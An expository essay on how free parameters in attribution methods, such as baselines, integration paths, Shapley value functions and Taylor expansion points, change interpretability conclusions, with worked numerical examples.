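# Free parameters in attribution methods and how they change interpretability conclusions

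## What attribution methods leave to the analyst

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the model's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, or among its internal parts. The result, called an attribution, is a list of numbers, one for each input or part, positive where it pushed the output up and negative where it pushed the output down. These methods belong to interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the attempt to find out what models learn and why they act as they do. Most attribution methods have free parameters, which are settings that the analyst has to choose because neither the theory behind the method nor the model supplies them.

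The choice of baseline, the reference input to which an attribution method compares the actual input, can determine which inputs get credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a simple example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A model multiplies two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and both inputs equal 1, so the output is 1. The analyst applies integrated gradients, which averages the model's slope for each input along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the distance the input has moved. From a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs rise from 0 to 1 and each slope averages ½, so each input gets half the credit. From (1, 0), the first input doesn't move, so the second gets all the credit. From (0, 1), the first gets all of it. Two analysts can therefore apply the same method to the same model and input, make no calculation errors, and reach opposite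 conclusions about which input mattered.

Real networks behave the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and correctly labels a picture of a killer whale. With an all-black image as the baseline, which is a common choice, integrated gradients gives the black parts of the whale no credit because those pixels match the baseline. If the analyst picks another color, pixels of that color get no credit instead.

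### Basic terms

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with constants that training adjusts using examples. A network that classifies images computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Analysts often apply attribution methods to a logit, though some apply them to the probability.

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when each input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. It needs no baseline, but it misleads wherever the model's response has leveled off. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so the gradient makes the model's one input look almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients avoids this by accumulating slopes along the whole path from 0 to 1,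 but it requires the analyst to choose a baseline, the point where the path starts.

Many methods satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This does not guarantee that the total is divided correctly among the inputs. In the multiplication example, the three baselines give attributions of (½, ½), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and each pair sums to 1. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for every baseline, so completeness cannot help an analyst choose one.

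The terms for attribution to internal parts come mostly from work on language models. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nearly all of them are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it. To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it by overwriting its activation, the numbers it produced for this input, and see how the model's answer changes. The replacement value, which might be zero or an average, is another free parameter. A circuit is a subgraph of components and connections that researchers say produces a given behavior. Among the early findings in language models, Barez and colleagues mention circuits for indirect object identification, the task of inferring that "Mary" should follow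 "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists encountered this problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions a researcher makes during a study, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to drop, which measures to combine and what to control for. They read roughly 30 articles in one journal and found different rules for excluding implausibly fast responses in reaction-time experiments. Some researchers excluded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, others used 150, 200 or 300, and others used percentiles or standard deviations. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the better result.

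Simmons and colleagues used simulations to measure how much flexibility in analysis raises the rate of false positives. They generated random data that contained no effect and applied the usual significance threshold, which should produce false positives 5% of the time. When a researcher could choose between two outcome measures or their average, 9.5% of samples produced a false positive. When the researcher could also choose the sample size, whether to control for one variable, and which experimental conditions to report, 60.7% did.

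They also ran a real experiment with an impossible result. Students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were, by their dates of birth, nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard a control song (p = .040). Every statement in the short report was true, but it mentioned only 20 students and an adjustment for father's age. The full report included 34 students, a third song, many other questions, and a check of the results after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was no longer significant (p = .33).

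Simmons and colleagues blamed ambiguity about how to make the decisions and the researcher's wish for a particular result, and did not think bad faith was needed. Both are common in interpretability. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a large network, so an analyst tends to judge a map by whether it looks sensible. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked those who saw a conflict which one they would rely on. About a third of the reasons participants gave were that one explanation fit their intuition better. An analyst who picks a baseline by intuition will tend to confirm what they already believed about the model.

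The analogy has limits. A psychologist's false positive comes from chance variation in a sample of people, and the 5% threshold sets a benchmark for how often it should occur. A trained network is fixed, most attributions of it involve no sampling of subjects, and there is usually no agreed error rate to exceed. Trying another setting also takes some computing time, whereas the psychologist would need to recruit more participants. This makes the flexibility easier to abuse but also easier to expose, for instance with multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible combination of choices. The idea has already reached interpretability research. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites the psychology paper and states in its subtitle that circuit-level evidence "does not survive defensible analytic variation".

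### Three kinds of setting

Free parameters do different jobs, and what a changed result means depends on the job.

Some free parameters define the question being asked. A baseline specifies what the input is compared with, and attributions can't be computed without that comparison. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of attribution in the geosciences, calls the task ill-defined until the analyst fixes a baseline, even for very simple models. The task itself creates this need, which would remain if networks were transparent. The choice of output (logit or probability), the choice of unit (single pixels or whole regions) and the replacement for an ablated component also define the question. When changing one of these changes the result, the two results are answers to different questions. Some questions suit a model better than others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language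 Models* (2026) uses the symbol that hides a token from the model as its baseline, because the model was trained to treat that symbol as missing information. Models trained only to predict the next token have no such symbol, and a vector of zeros is an input they did not receive in training.

Other settings affect only how closely the method approximates an answer that the question has already fixed. For the leveling curve with a baseline of 0, the exact attribution is 0.993. A computer approximates it by sampling the slope at a finite number of evenly spaced points along the line, the last of them at the input itself. One point gives 0.03, ten give 0.77, a hundred give 0.97 and five hundred give 0.99. If a result changes with the number of integration steps, the change comes from numerical error, which more steps can reduce. Completeness lets the analyst check for this error by comparing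 the sum of the attributions with the known difference in output, though errors in separate inputs can cancel and leave an accurate total. Krishna and colleagues checked more directly by raising the number of samples or steps until the attributions stopped changing, and settled on 1,500 steps for integrated gradients on their tabular data.

The random seed is the standard example of an arbitrary setting. It starts the random-number generator and so determines which samples a method draws. No one can have a reason to prefer seed 42 to seed 43. If a conclusion changes between them, it reflects the draw rather than the model, and the analyst should report the average and spread over many seeds. A larger sample at the analysis stage reduces the seed's influence if the seed controls only the sampling, but doesn't help if the seed starts the training of an auxiliary tool, because different seeds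 may have produced different tools.

It is not always obvious whether a setting controls the accuracy of an approximation or changes what is being explained. SmoothGrad, another attribution method, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. The number of noisy copies affects how accurately that average is estimated. Sarpong and Commey show that the average, if the gradients keep their signs, equals the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. Widening the noise therefore changes which function the analyst is explaining, and more computation will not make the results from two widths agree.

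### When dependence on a baseline is correct behavior

Sarpong and Commey conclude that baseline dependence is generally "the correct behaviour." They count it as a failure only when researchers do not say which baseline they used, or when they present an attribution as canonical even though it depends on a free parameter.

This seems right for settings that define the question. In the multiplication model, it is true that "compared with (1, 0), the second input accounts for the whole increase," and the same is true of the first input compared with (0, 1). The two statements conflict only if both analysts leave out the comparison and write that their input drove the prediction. A paper that omits its baseline creates the same conflict, because readers cannot tell which question the heat map answers. A paper that names its baseline in the methods section but then reports "the features the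 model relies on" still presents its result as the only answer.

However, this defense doesn't rule out a concealed search. An analyst could try six baselines, keep the map that looks best, and name its baseline accurately without claiming that it is canonical. This would meet both of Sarpong and Commey's conditions, but readers wouldn't know about the other five baselines. The short report on the Beatles song had the same problem, since it named the control variable it used but concealed the search. The defense also doesn't cover approximation settings and seeds, where dependence is error or noise however openly the analyst reports it.

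### Disagreement between methods and within one method

Much of the literature on conflicting explanations compares different methods. Krishna and colleagues called such conflicts the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The team then compared six methods on four datasets. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods order the features identically, 0 when the orderings are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple data points. On images, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which perturb the input and measure how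 the output changes, agreed much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across whole image regions.

It is hard to know what to conclude about a model from such conflicts, because different methods compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey remark that it would be strange if some of them agreed. They distinguish disagreement between integrated gradients and SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP) from cases where one fully specified method gives a different ordering on different runs. The case that matters most for free parameters lies between these two, when one method is used under two specifications. A specification is one complete set of values for all the free parameters of an analysis. Readers who see "SHAP" in one paper and "SmoothGrad" in another know that the methods differ, but when two figures are both captioned "integrated gradients", readers can't tell from the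 captions that the specifications differ.

The interviews suggest which changes between specifications matter. The data scientists said explanations disagreed when the top features, their order or their signs differed. One recalled a bankruptcy that counted toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Hardly anyone cared about the raw values, which 24 of the 25 thought were not directly comparable across methods. Values are easier to compare within one method, but the same distinction is useful there. A reversal occurs when two defensible settings (ones a competent analyst could justify) support contradictory statements. A shift occurs when the values change but still support the same statement.

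An invented loan model shows both. To score an applicant, it doubles their income (in tens of thousands) and adds their years of credit history. The applicant in this example has an income of 5 and a credit history of 4 years. For a linear model like this one, each input's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value.

| Baseline (income, history) | Credit to income | Credit to history | Sum | Statement |
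|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty form (0, 0) | 10 | 4 | 14 | Both raised the score, income more |
| Weakest applicant on file (1, 0) | 8 | 4 | 12 | Both raised the score, income more |
| Average applicant (4, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 | Both raised the score, history more |
| Average approved applicant (8, 1) | −6 | 3 | −3 | Income lowered the score |

Changing the baseline from the empty form to the weakest applicant produces a shift. Changing it next to the average applicant reverses the ranking, and using the average approved applicant reverses the sign for income. Completeness holds in every row. Whether a change counts as a reversal also depends on how much the analyst set out to claim. "Credit history raised the score" holds under all four baselines, "income raised the score" holds under three, and "income contributed 10 points" holds only under the one that produced it. An analyst who wants to know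 whether a finding is robust therefore has to write the claim down before varying the settings, because it is easy to reword it afterwards to fit the results.

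## Choosing the baseline that stands for an absent input

The loan model was linear, so each input had one fixed weight. In a neural network, the effect of one input changes with its own value and the values of the others, so integrated gradients uses an average slope. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for neural networks.

### How integrated gradients divides the output

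Call the input x, the baseline x′ and the model's output F, and number the inputs with i. The points on the straight line from x′ to x are x′ + α(x − x′) for α between 0 and 1. A small step along this line moves every input at once, and the output changes by a sum with one term per input: the slope for that input times the distance it moved. Adding these changes over the whole line gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′). Collecting the terms that belong to input i gives its attribution:

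IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of F with respect to input i, and the integral averages it over the line. Completeness follows because the attributions divide the total change in F among the inputs. The derivation holds for any continuous function that has a slope almost everywhere, which includes ordinary networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that sampling the slope at 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the true value. However, they used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

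The multiplication model F = x₁x₂ can describe a shop's revenue, where x₁ is the price and x₂ is the number of units sold. On a day when the shop sells one unit at a price of 3, revenue is 3. Along the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to (3, 1), the slope for price, which equals the number of units, averages ½, and the slope for units, which equals the price, averages 1.5. The attribution is therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 for price and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 for units.

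### Two conditions that leave the baseline open

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, because the attributions then divide up the output itself and the reader can ignore the baseline. They also require the baseline to carry no signal. A very slight change to a photograph of a microscope can make the network give it a score of zero for "elephant", and using that image as the baseline would fill the attributions with artifacts from the microscope. For images they suggest a black baseline. For text they suggest replacing each word's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it, with zeros. No real word has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

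In the revenue model, the first condition does little to narrow the choice of baseline, because every baseline with a price of zero or no units sold has a score of exactly zero.

| Baseline (price, units) | Credit to price | Credit to units | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on offer (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Price and units mattered equally |
| On sale at 2, no buyers (2, 0) | 0.5 | 2.5 | Units mattered five times as much as price |
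| Two units given away (0, 2) | 4.5 | −1.5 | Price raised revenue, units lowered it |

The attributions sum to 3 in every row, but between the last two rows the ranking reverses and the attribution to units changes sign. Whether the second condition picks out (0, 0) depends on the shop. The shop can have a day with no customers at its usual price, but it may never charge a price of zero. The formula x₁x₂ doesn't determine which of these cases counts as "no signal", so the analyst has to decide.

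The same gap exists for images. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that a pure-noise image has as little signal as a black one. The advantage they mention for black is that edges may look cleaner in the resulting map, which has no bearing on what the network did. The near-zero condition also makes sense only for probabilities. A logit of zero has no special meaning, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

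### What each fixed baseline compares

An all-zero baseline gave the black parts of the killer whale no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example where the same flaw is more serious. A blood sugar reading of 0 would be fatal, and a model might correctly rate such a patient as high-risk, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give blood sugar no credit for the prediction. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, point out that zero can also be an ordinary value, such as one of the categories in a dataset that encodes them as 0, 1, 2 and 3.

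The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on preprocessing. Many analysts rescale each feature before training so that its mean is 0, which makes a vector of zeros represent an average case. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The system never visits the all-zero state in the original units, but after rescaling, zero is its mean state. Two papers that both report a "zero baseline" may therefore have used different baselines.

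A mean baseline compares an input with the average case, which may never occur. Higgs and colleagues warn that this is common when there are many variables. For example, the average of a thousand photographs is a blur that resembles none of them, and training does not ensure that the network behaves sensibly on it.

Other image baselines try to remove the blind spot that a fixed color creates. The maximum-distance baseline changes every pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from its current value, so every pixel differs from its baseline value. But the result is a harsh negative of the original, which still contains much of the information it should hide. A blurred copy of the image looks more like missing information to a person, but it keeps the picture's coarse layout, so the attributions are biased toward fine detail. A patch of plain sky barely changes when blurred,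 so it gets little credit even if the network depends on it.

A random-noise baseline favors no particular color, but any single draw will closely match some pixels by chance, and those pixels lose credit. The type of noise also matters. Uniform noise is independent of the image, while Gaussian noise adds random changes to the image's own pixel values. The width of the Gaussian is another free parameter, and when it is narrow, the baseline is nearly a copy of the image.

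The geoscience study *Carefully choose the baseline* used a network that predicts global mean temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. Higgs and colleagues summarize its results for three baselines, all of them reasonable choices. With a baseline of zero, the analyst asks why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and the credit spreads over the tropics and subtropics. With the average climate of 1850 to 1880, the analyst asks what made 2022 warmer than the preindustrial period, and the credit goes to land and the midlatitude oceans. With a map for 2025, the analyst asks why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025, and the attributions are small.

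### Averaging over many baselines

An analyst can remove the accidents of a single random baseline by averaging the attributions from many. The baseline is then a probability distribution, D, instead of a single input. Erion and colleagues developed this idea into expected gradients:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from D and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each sample uses one baseline and one point on the line from it to the input, so the analyst doesn't have to compute a full integral for every baseline. The number of samples affects only the accuracy of the estimate, although *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds that expected gradients takes more samples to converge than integrated gradients. The choice of D determines what the attributions measure, because it sets which baselines the input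 is compared with.

The training data is an obvious candidate for D, since it consists of inputs that occur. The attributions then explain how this input differs from typical ones. Using the mean of the training data as a single baseline can give different attributions. Suppose the shop's records contain equal numbers of days at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Averaging the two sets of attributions in the table gives 2.5 to price and 0.5 to units, with a sum of 3. The mean of those days is (1, 1), a day that never happened. With this mean as the baseline, price gets 2 and units get 0, because the day being explained also had one unit sold. So units sold appear to have contributed to revenue when the real days are the baselines, but not when their mean is.

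The training data isn't always the right D, because the analyst may want a narrower comparison. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj et al., 2024) studies a network that searches simulated particle collisions for a hypothetical heavy quark. Physicists want to know what distinguishes collisions that produce the quark (the signal) from ordinary collisions that leave similar traces (the background). A vector of zeros represents the background poorly, because some of the measured quantities can't be zero, and for others, such as angles, zero is a specific physical arrangement.

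The team used about 200 background events as baselines, about 20 from each of ten processes, and averaged the attributions over 5,000 signal events. They did this once with the processes weighted equally and once with each weighted by how often it occurs at the collider. Total transverse momentum, a measure of how much energy flies out sideways from the beam, ranked first under both weightings and under the zero baseline. The rest of the ranking was less stable. The physicists expected the momentum of the lepton (an electron or a similar particle) and the missing energy to rank high, but neither was among the top features with the zero baseline. The masses of particle jets ranked in the top five instead, even though they barely differ between signal and background.

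To check the rankings, Bardhan and colleagues retrained the network on only the top few features from each list. Features chosen with background baselines gave better accuracy than those chosen with the zero baseline, until the lists reached about 15 features. This is fair evidence that the zero baseline gave a misleading ranking of which features separate signal from background. It is weaker evidence about the original network, which may have relied on features that a retrained network could do without. The weighting of the background baselines also mattered. Equal weights put the uninformative jet masses in the top five, and the masses dropped well down the list only with realistic weights.

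### Baselines on the decision boundary

For a two-class classifier, "neutral" can also mean an input for which the classes tie. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that the baseline should be the closest point to the input that produces a tie and lies within the range of the data. This contradicts the 2017 advice, which requires an output near 0, because a tie in the same two-class network gives an output of 0.5.

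Morasso and colleagues search for a tie, where the model's output is 0.5, by starting from an example and stepping toward randomly drawn members of whichever class has the lower score. The steps get smaller as the output approaches 0.5. They tested this algorithm on four synthetic datasets. The smallest had two features, and the largest consisted of simulated brain images with 5,290 features, of which 53 carried information. Every attribution was positive when the baseline was the closest tie, but some were negative when it was distant or random. Morasso and colleagues regard the negative values as corruption, because a long line from the baseline to the input can cross the decision boundary several times and pick up slopes from unrelated parts of the boundary.

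However, the positive signs follow from geometry and can hide what an analyst wants to know. In a linear model, the shortest path to the boundary moves each input in proportion to its weight, so each input's share of the credit is proportional to the square of its weight. The shares therefore depend only on the model's weights, not on the applicant. The loan model has weights of 2 for income and 1 for credit history, so income gets four fifths of the credit for every applicant, including one with no income and thirty years of credit history.

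Which baseline is closest also depends on the units of the features. If the bank records income in thousands instead of tens of thousands, income's weight becomes 0.2 and its share of the credit falls from 80% to about 4%, although the model's predictions stay the same. With a fixed baseline such as the average applicant, the share wouldn't change, because income's distance from the baseline grows tenfold as its weight shrinks tenfold. Standardizing the features first would remove the dependence on recorded units, but the result would then depend on the spread of the data used to standardize them. The tests on synthetic data don't resolve this because Morasso and colleagues did not compare their attributions with known correct ones.

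### Early comparisons on images and tables

Researchers have also tried to choose baselines by experiment. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) computed attributions for 1,000 correctly classified photographs with each of its baselines, removed the highest-ranked pixels and recorded how fast the network's score for the right class fell. A faster fall suggests that the removed pixels mattered to the score. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result depended partly on how well the baseline matched the test. In another test, which removed a box around the center of each attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random noise. The article concluded that no baseline was best.

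Haug and colleagues ran a similar test a year later on five tabular datasets, covering physical activity, card fraud, crime rates, spam and criminal defendants. They combined four attribution methods with six baselines, replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise, and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Again no baseline was best in every case, but the ranking differed from the one on photographs. Uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, and the maximum-distance baseline often did little or no better than a random control. Gaussian noise and averages over training samples did well.

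Their explanation is that columns in a table have very different distributions, so a row of uniform noise lies far from any real record. This is plausible, though they didn't test it separately. A constant baseline also did well, which is less surprising given that they had standardized the continuous features, so a constant of zero would be the average value of each one. The two studies suggest that a baseline that scores well in a benchmark on one kind of data may not work well on another. The scores themselves also depend on what replaces the removed inputs, which is part of the choice of evaluation metric.

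### The path as a second free parameter

The baseline and the input fix only the two ends of the route. In the revenue model, an analyst could go from (0, 0) to (3, 1) by raising the price first and the number of units afterwards. Raising the price while nothing sells earns nothing, so price gets 0 and units get 3. In the opposite order, price gets 3 and units get 0. The straight line gives 1.5 to each. For a general path γ(α), the attribution is

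Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂γᵢ × dγᵢ/dα dα

and completeness holds for every path, just as it does for every baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, which requires equal credit for two inputs that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values at both the baseline and the point being explained. The straight line is the only single path that always meets this requirement, but averaging over several paths can meet it too. For F = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the straight line gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is always the smaller along it. Averaging over the two possible orders of changing one input at a time gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

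*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gives another argument for using a straight-line path inside a network. The activations of a hidden layer form a vector with no natural axes, so an analyst can rotate the coordinates until the whole vector lies along one axis. With a baseline of zero, that axis should then get all the credit, because the vector is zero along the others. Any path that bends gives some credit to other axes in at least some cases, so only the straight line always meets this requirement. The argument works for hidden layers but not for inputs such as pixels or income, whose axes have their own meaning.

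Apollo Research has no comparable argument for the baseline. Zero and the average activation over a dataset are both candidates. With the average, attributions for consecutive layers don't add up, because a layer's average output usually differs from its output for its average input. One commenter on the post rejects completeness, and without it the argument for path methods fails, because completeness is one of the requirements that single them out.

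The symmetry and rotation arguments also don't account for the inputs along the line. A straight line from a black image to a photograph passes only through dim copies of the photograph, which a network may handle well. But as Higgs and colleagues note, a line between two real states of the atmosphere may pass through states with no physical meaning. Researchers have therefore designed other paths. Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest slopes first, to avoid regions where the output is erratic. Other methods gradually sharpen a blurred copy of the image, or use a generative model to keep each intermediate image realistic.

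Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, designed a path from baseline to image that adds broad structure before fine detail. They used singular value decomposition to break the difference between baseline and image into components, ranked by how much of the difference each accounts for, and added the largest first. They compared this spectral path with the straight line and the guided path on 500 photographs, using three baselines and the ResNet18 network. Their score, where higher is better, measures how much the network's confidence differs between adding pixels in order of attribution and removing them in that order.

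| Path | Black baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.1471 |
| Guided | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.0780 |
| Spectral | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.0316 |

The score of integrated gradients nearly doubles when the baseline changes from black to blurred, while the spectral path's score barely changes. The ranking of methods changes too, with the guided path second for a black baseline, first for the mean and last for a blurred copy. The spectral path beats integrated gradients with all three baselines, but its score is anywhere from about 3% higher to more than twice as high. Since black is the usual default, a paper that tested only black would have made integrated gradients look much worse than it does with a blurred baseline.

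Kim and colleagues' spectral path reduced the dependence on the baseline, at least for photographs, but a stable average score doesn't show that the maps stayed the same, since different maps can score equally well. The path also adds a free parameter that needs tuning, which controls how much the stages overlap. On photographs of pets, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score from 0.5210 to 0.3631. In a small trial on text, the spectral path approached the performance of integrated gradients only with a large overlap, which makes the path nearly straight.

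### Shapley values and the meaning of absence

Averaging over every order of changing the inputs gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. The analyst reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, records how much the output changes when input i arrives, and averages this change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

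The sum covers every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i, where d is the number of inputs and |S| is the size of S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. The value function v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. Because d inputs have 2^d subsets, exact calculation is rarely feasible for more than about 20 inputs, so methods such as KernelSHAP estimate the result from a sample of subsets.

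Shapley proved that this formula is the only one with four reasonable properties, among them completeness and zero credit for an input that never changes v. Defenders of Shapley values often cite this result, but it assumes v is already defined. Most models can't run with an input missing, so someone has to decide how to define v. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in the method.

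The simplest option is to fill in absent inputs from a single baseline. In the revenue model with a baseline of (2, 0), revenue is 0 when neither actual value is known, 0 with only the price, 2 with only the units and 3 with both. Price adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, averaging 0.5. Units add 2 or 3, averaging 2.5. Integrated gradients gives exactly the same results from this baseline, and the two methods also match on the other two rows of the revenue table. In this model, changing the baseline therefore reverses the conclusion whichever of the two methods is used. Higgs and colleagues report that in earlier geoscience studies, the two methods gave almost identical results when they shared a baseline. The minimum function shows that they can still disagree with a shared baseline.

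Most users of Shapley values average over data instead of using one baseline, in one of two ways. The interventional version fills in the absent inputs with values from random records, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version averages only over cases that agree with the known inputs. If F is the model, S is the set of known inputs and X is a random record, the first is v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)] and the second is v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]. The two agree when the inputs are independent of each other, but generally differ when the inputs are correlated.

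A model with two inputs shows how much attributions can differ between baselines. Each input is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and the two always match. The model outputs the first input, F = x₁, and the analyst wants to explain its output at (1, 1).

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | ½ | ½ |
| Output with only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only x₂ known | ½ | 1 |
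| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit to x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

The versions differ only in the third row. The interventional version fills in x₁ with a fresh coin flip even though x₂ = 1 is known, so the output stays at ½. The conditional version uses the fact that the coins match, so learning that x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1 and raises the expected output to 1. Whichever input is revealed first then gets all the credit, so each gets 0.25 on average. An analyst who reads the credits as a list of what the model uses would conclude from the interventional version that the model ignores x₂, and from the conditional version that it uses x₂.

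### The dispute over conditioning

*Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (Janzing et al., 2020) supports the interventional version, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) also objects to conditioning. The coins illustrate their argument. The purpose is to explain the function F, and x₂ does not appear in F, so changing x₂ by hand would never change the output. Giving x₂ a quarter of a point confuses a property of the data with a property of the model, and an auditor could blame the model for relying on a feature it never uses.

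*Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas et al., 2021) and *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye et al., 2020) argue that explanations should respect the dependence between inputs. The interventional version runs the model on inputs that can't occur, in this case (1, 0) and (0, 1). This does no harm when F = x₁. But a second model, G = 11x₁ − 10x₂, gives the same output as F on every input that occurs, and its interventional credits at (1, 1) are 5.5 and −5. These credits suggest that the two inputs have large opposing effects, even though G just reports the coin. Training data gives no reason to prefer F to G, so a network could learn either. The conditional version gives 0.25 to each input for both models.

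Much depends on whether one input could change without the other. If x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors and one might fail, the difference between F and G matters, and the conditional version hides it. If they are the same measurement in two units, then (1, 0) is impossible and the large credits for G have no practical meaning. I don't expect a general theorem to settle this, because the answer depends on how people will use the model.

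The conditional version also takes more computation, because the analyst has to estimate how each group of inputs depends on the rest. This requires a second model with its own free parameters. Analysts often use the software's default version without noticing that they have made a choice. Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP uses the interventional version by default, while TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, offers an interventional setting and one that approximates the conditional version. The two settings give different attributions whenever features are correlated, and both appear in papers under the name TreeSHAP. Some analysts reduce the disagreement by removing correlated features first. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of monsoon storms that removed features until no remaining pair had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This makes the two versions agree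 more closely, but the model being explained then has fewer inputs.

An analyst can avoid the reversal in the coin example by stating the claim more precisely. "The output does not change when someone changes x₂ alone" and "knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output" are both true. A bank needs the first, interventional kind of claim to check whether its model reads an applicant's postcode. Even if the bank's analysis gives the postcode zero credit, a regulator needs the second, conditional kind to find out whether postcodes predict the bank's decisions.

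## Choosing the expansion point of a Taylor decomposition

A Taylor expansion estimates a function's value at one point from its value and slopes at another. A first-order expansion uses only the slopes and ignores curvature. For a model f, an input x and an expansion point x̃, the expansion is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∂f(x̃)/∂xᵢ + remainder

Each term in the sum belongs to a single input, so an analyst can treat the terms as credits. The remainder is what the linear estimate misses. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) leaves the remainder out of the credits because most of it comes from several inputs acting together, so it is hard to divide among them.

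The expansion point resembles a baseline, but a Taylor expansion uses the slopes only at that point, while integrated gradients uses them along the whole line from the baseline to the input. In the shop's revenue model, a price of 3 and one unit sold bring in 3. If the analyst expands at (2, 0), the slope for price equals the number of units, 0, and the slope for units equals the price, 2. Price therefore gets 0, units get 2, and the missing 1 is remainder. At (0, 0) both slopes are 0, so neither input gets any credit. Expanding at the input, (3, 1), removes the remainder, but the credits are again zero because nothing changes between the expansion point and the input. An expansion point closer to the input makes the estimate more accurate but leaves less to explain.

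Montavon and colleagues describe the expansion point as the method's "one free variable". They recommend a root point, where the model's output is zero, as near to the input as possible. For a picture of a building among trees, their ideal root is the same picture with only the building blurred. For a real network, finding the nearest root takes a slow search that may fail. They tested the method on images of two handwritten digits, where the network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3. The credit computed from near roots fell mostly on the right digit, but a large part of the output was left in the remainder.

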